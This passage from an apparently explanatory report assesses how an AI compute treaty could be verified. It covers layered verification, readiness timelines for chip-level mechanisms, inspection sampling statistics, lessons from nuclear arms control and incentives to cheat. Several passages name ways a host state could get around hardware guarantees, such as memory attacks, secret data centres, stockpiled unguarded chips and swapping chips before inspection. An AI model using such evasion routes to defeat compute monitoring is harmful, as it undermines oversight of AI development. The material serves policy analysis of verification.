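Baker and colleagues would combine technical evidence with evidence from people. They assume that the host is a state determined to hide its violations and that a chip's supplier may be untrustworthy. Even so, they think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification:

1. security features inside AI chips;
2. taps on the network between chips, a category in which they include flexHEG;
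3. sensors that measure things like power use, combined with recomputation of declared work;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. That seems optimistic for interviews, which would depend on finding someone who knows about the violation and can't lie convincingly. They acknowledge that the effectiveness of the last three layers is unclear, and that a host could probably get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress.

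Combining layers can make up for weak ones. If each of the six layers had a 40 per cent chance of detecting a violation and all were independent, the chance that at least one detected it would be 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95 per cent. But the three layers that involve people may all depend on whether the same small group keeps quiet. If those three count as one layer, the chance falls to 87 per cent. The network taps and power sensors might also rely on the same secure cluster. If those two also count as one layer, the chance falls to 78 per cent.

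The layers cover only computing on the scale of thousands of chips running for months. That suits a limit of 10²⁵, but a much lower limit would require more intrusive methods.

### How soon it could be ready

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and rates how ready each is. States could use physical inspections, power monitoring and cloud companies' billing records now. Counting operations securely on the chip, proving how a model was trained and flexHEG all need more research. Requiring several governments to sign before a chip will start a training run is still speculative. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are generally the least ready, although physical inspection is an important exception. These ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, so secret government work could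 be further ahead.

Other estimates look inconsistent at first:

| What would be ready | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Now | Scher and Thiergart; Ansari |
| Demonstration of a traffic gateway | A few months for a small team | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Tamper-evident enclosure for existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| One form of flexHEG, designed and tested | Less than 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
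| FlexHEG added to existing hardware or firmware | 2 to 4 years, if integration is straightforward | Petrie and Aarne |
| FlexHEG built into the chips used for the most advanced AI | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Widespread use of the most critical treaty mechanisms | 6 to more than 8 years | Ansari |

Much of the difference comes from what each estimate measures. A team can test a prototype long before manufacturers have replaced most of the world's chips. If a manufacturer began work at the start of 2027, Petrie and Aarne's estimate would place built-in flexHEG between late 2030 and late 2034. AI programming tools may have shortened the software work since Petrie and Aarne made that estimate, but factories still need time to produce the chips.

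Ansari worries that this could be too late. Governments can fairly easily require new features in chips while a few companies make nearly all the chips, but that advantage could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one. Scher and Thiergart are less concerned about waiting for hardware. They agree that most of the mechanisms they studied need years of research, but argue that inspectors with more access can often replace missing technology. They think that states with enough political will could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon.

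Access is a good substitute for counting the chips in a building. Inspectors would need the developer's code and records to find out what the chips computed, and a host may guard those more closely than the building. The sample agreement could therefore start with inspections, sealed racks and limits on connections between groups of chips, then add recomputation once the two sides have a cluster they both trust.

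Prototypes so far cover only parts of the problem. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had manufactured flexHEG or a related design for off-switches, or tested either against physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne had earlier mentioned a flexHEG prototype, but it only measured a chip's power use from outside. In 2026, Cankaya and colleagues simulated their gateway in software, where it handled 39 megabits per second. A typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,600 times as much. Others have built equipment that cleans traffic at that speed, but without the features that would let two rivals share it. Cankaya and colleagues also cite TamperSec, a project to protect AI hardware with tamper-proof enclosures.

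Export controls could provide a test of some of this equipment before a treaty depends on it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that checks on exported chips would be useful immediately and would also test methods for later international agreements.

### How much to depend on the chip

The studies also disagree about how far a treaty should rely on the chip's own security. Baker and colleagues think features inside the chip could eventually give the most precise evidence, but they would add devices outside it because many existing chips are insecure. Cankaya and colleagues avoid trusting the chip at all. They cite a 2026 survey that concluded no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

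Ansari's preference for tamper evidence is based on what different attackers can do. Companies would mostly attack the software, and well-funded criminal groups might attack individual devices. A state could open a chip and change its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. Ansari considers a back door added during design or manufacturing more dangerous because it would affect every chip.

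The cheap attacks on memory weaken part of this argument, because a prepared team needs only minutes per server and has to open the server but not the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists other ways around the hardware, such as moving devices to a secret data centre or stockpiling chips that never had the guarantees and so would be unaffected by better tamper protection.

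### Inspecting 300 chips out of 100,000

Suppose inspectors visit the data centre with 100,000 chips and examine 300 at random. The formula for checking records also works here, with *f* as the share of chips that the host has altered:

| Altered chips | Chance of finding at least one | Time those chips need to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 95% | 116 days |
| 100 (0.1%) | 26% | 3.2 years |

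The last column shows why a sample of 300 chips might be enough. A host that alters 1,000 chips can break the limit within four months, but will very probably be caught if inspectors visit during that time. A host that alters only 100 has a good chance of passing one inspection, but would need more than three years to break the limit. Inspectors who took a new sample every three months would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip over 12 visits in three years. If the limit were 10²⁴, 100 altered chips could break it in only 116 days, and inspectors would have to examine about 2,950 chips in a single visit to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one.

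All of this assumes that examining an altered chip reveals the alteration, and that the host cannot swap the chips or undo the changes before the inspectors arrive. If inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, their chance of detection in the first case drops from 95 to 78 per cent.

A thorough examination may destroy the chip. At $37,500 per chip, the average price in the smuggling scheme described earlier, destroying a sample of 300 would cost the host about $11 million. That is 0.3 per cent of the value of all the chips in the data centre, but the loss would recur at every visit. Inspectors could instead take apart only a few chips and examine the others in the sample without damaging them.

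### How chips differ from warheads

The world has about 360 times as many advanced AI chips as the IAEA has registered items of equipment. Sampling helps, because the number of chips to examine depends mainly on the share that the host has altered and very little on the total. It is harder to keep an accurate list of 20 million objects that companies buy, sell and repair. Ansari points out that chips also give off no radiation that could reveal them at a border.

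AI chips also go out of date quickly. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for the most advanced work 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Britain and Norway began work on their information barrier in 2007 and still called it a research tool in 2015. The parties to a chip treaty can't spend eight years approving a device for one chip model, so equipment that works with many kinds of chip has an advantage. Fast replacement also helps, because each new generation is a chance to build in better monitoring.

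The biggest difference may be that a host wants to keep using its chips. Inspectors can delay the dismantling of a warhead for a week at little cost, but a data centre that stops for a week loses a lot of money. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would accept an extra cost of 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it and 20 per cent with strong support from leadership.

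On the other hand, new chips are easier for a monitor to count because they are made in only a handful of factories. The nuclear powers, by contrast, had built thousands of warheads before anyone tried to verify their dismantlement.

### How certain a monitor has to be

Some governments may reject any arrangement that could miss a violation. A dispute over verification helped prevent a complete nuclear test ban in 1963, when the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. The two countries instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and went on testing underground for more than 25 years. A complete ban with three inspections a year might have missed some small explosions, but it would probably have prevented many of the tests that followed.

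How much cheating an agreement can tolerate depends on what a state can gain before it is caught. Petrie and colleagues describe a simple model in which an agreement can hold even if breaking it gives a state up to a 75 per cent chance of winning an AI race. They assume that an uncontrolled race has at least a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and that states value winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

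A rough calculation shows why these numbers are near the limit. Let the existing balance be worth 1, winning 1.5, and either losing or a catastrophe 0. Breaking the agreement is then worth

0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

which is almost the same as keeping it. If faster detection cut the chance of winning to 60 per cent, breaking the agreement would be worth only 0.81. But a state that valued winning at twice the existing balance would still put it at 1.08 and might decide to cheat.
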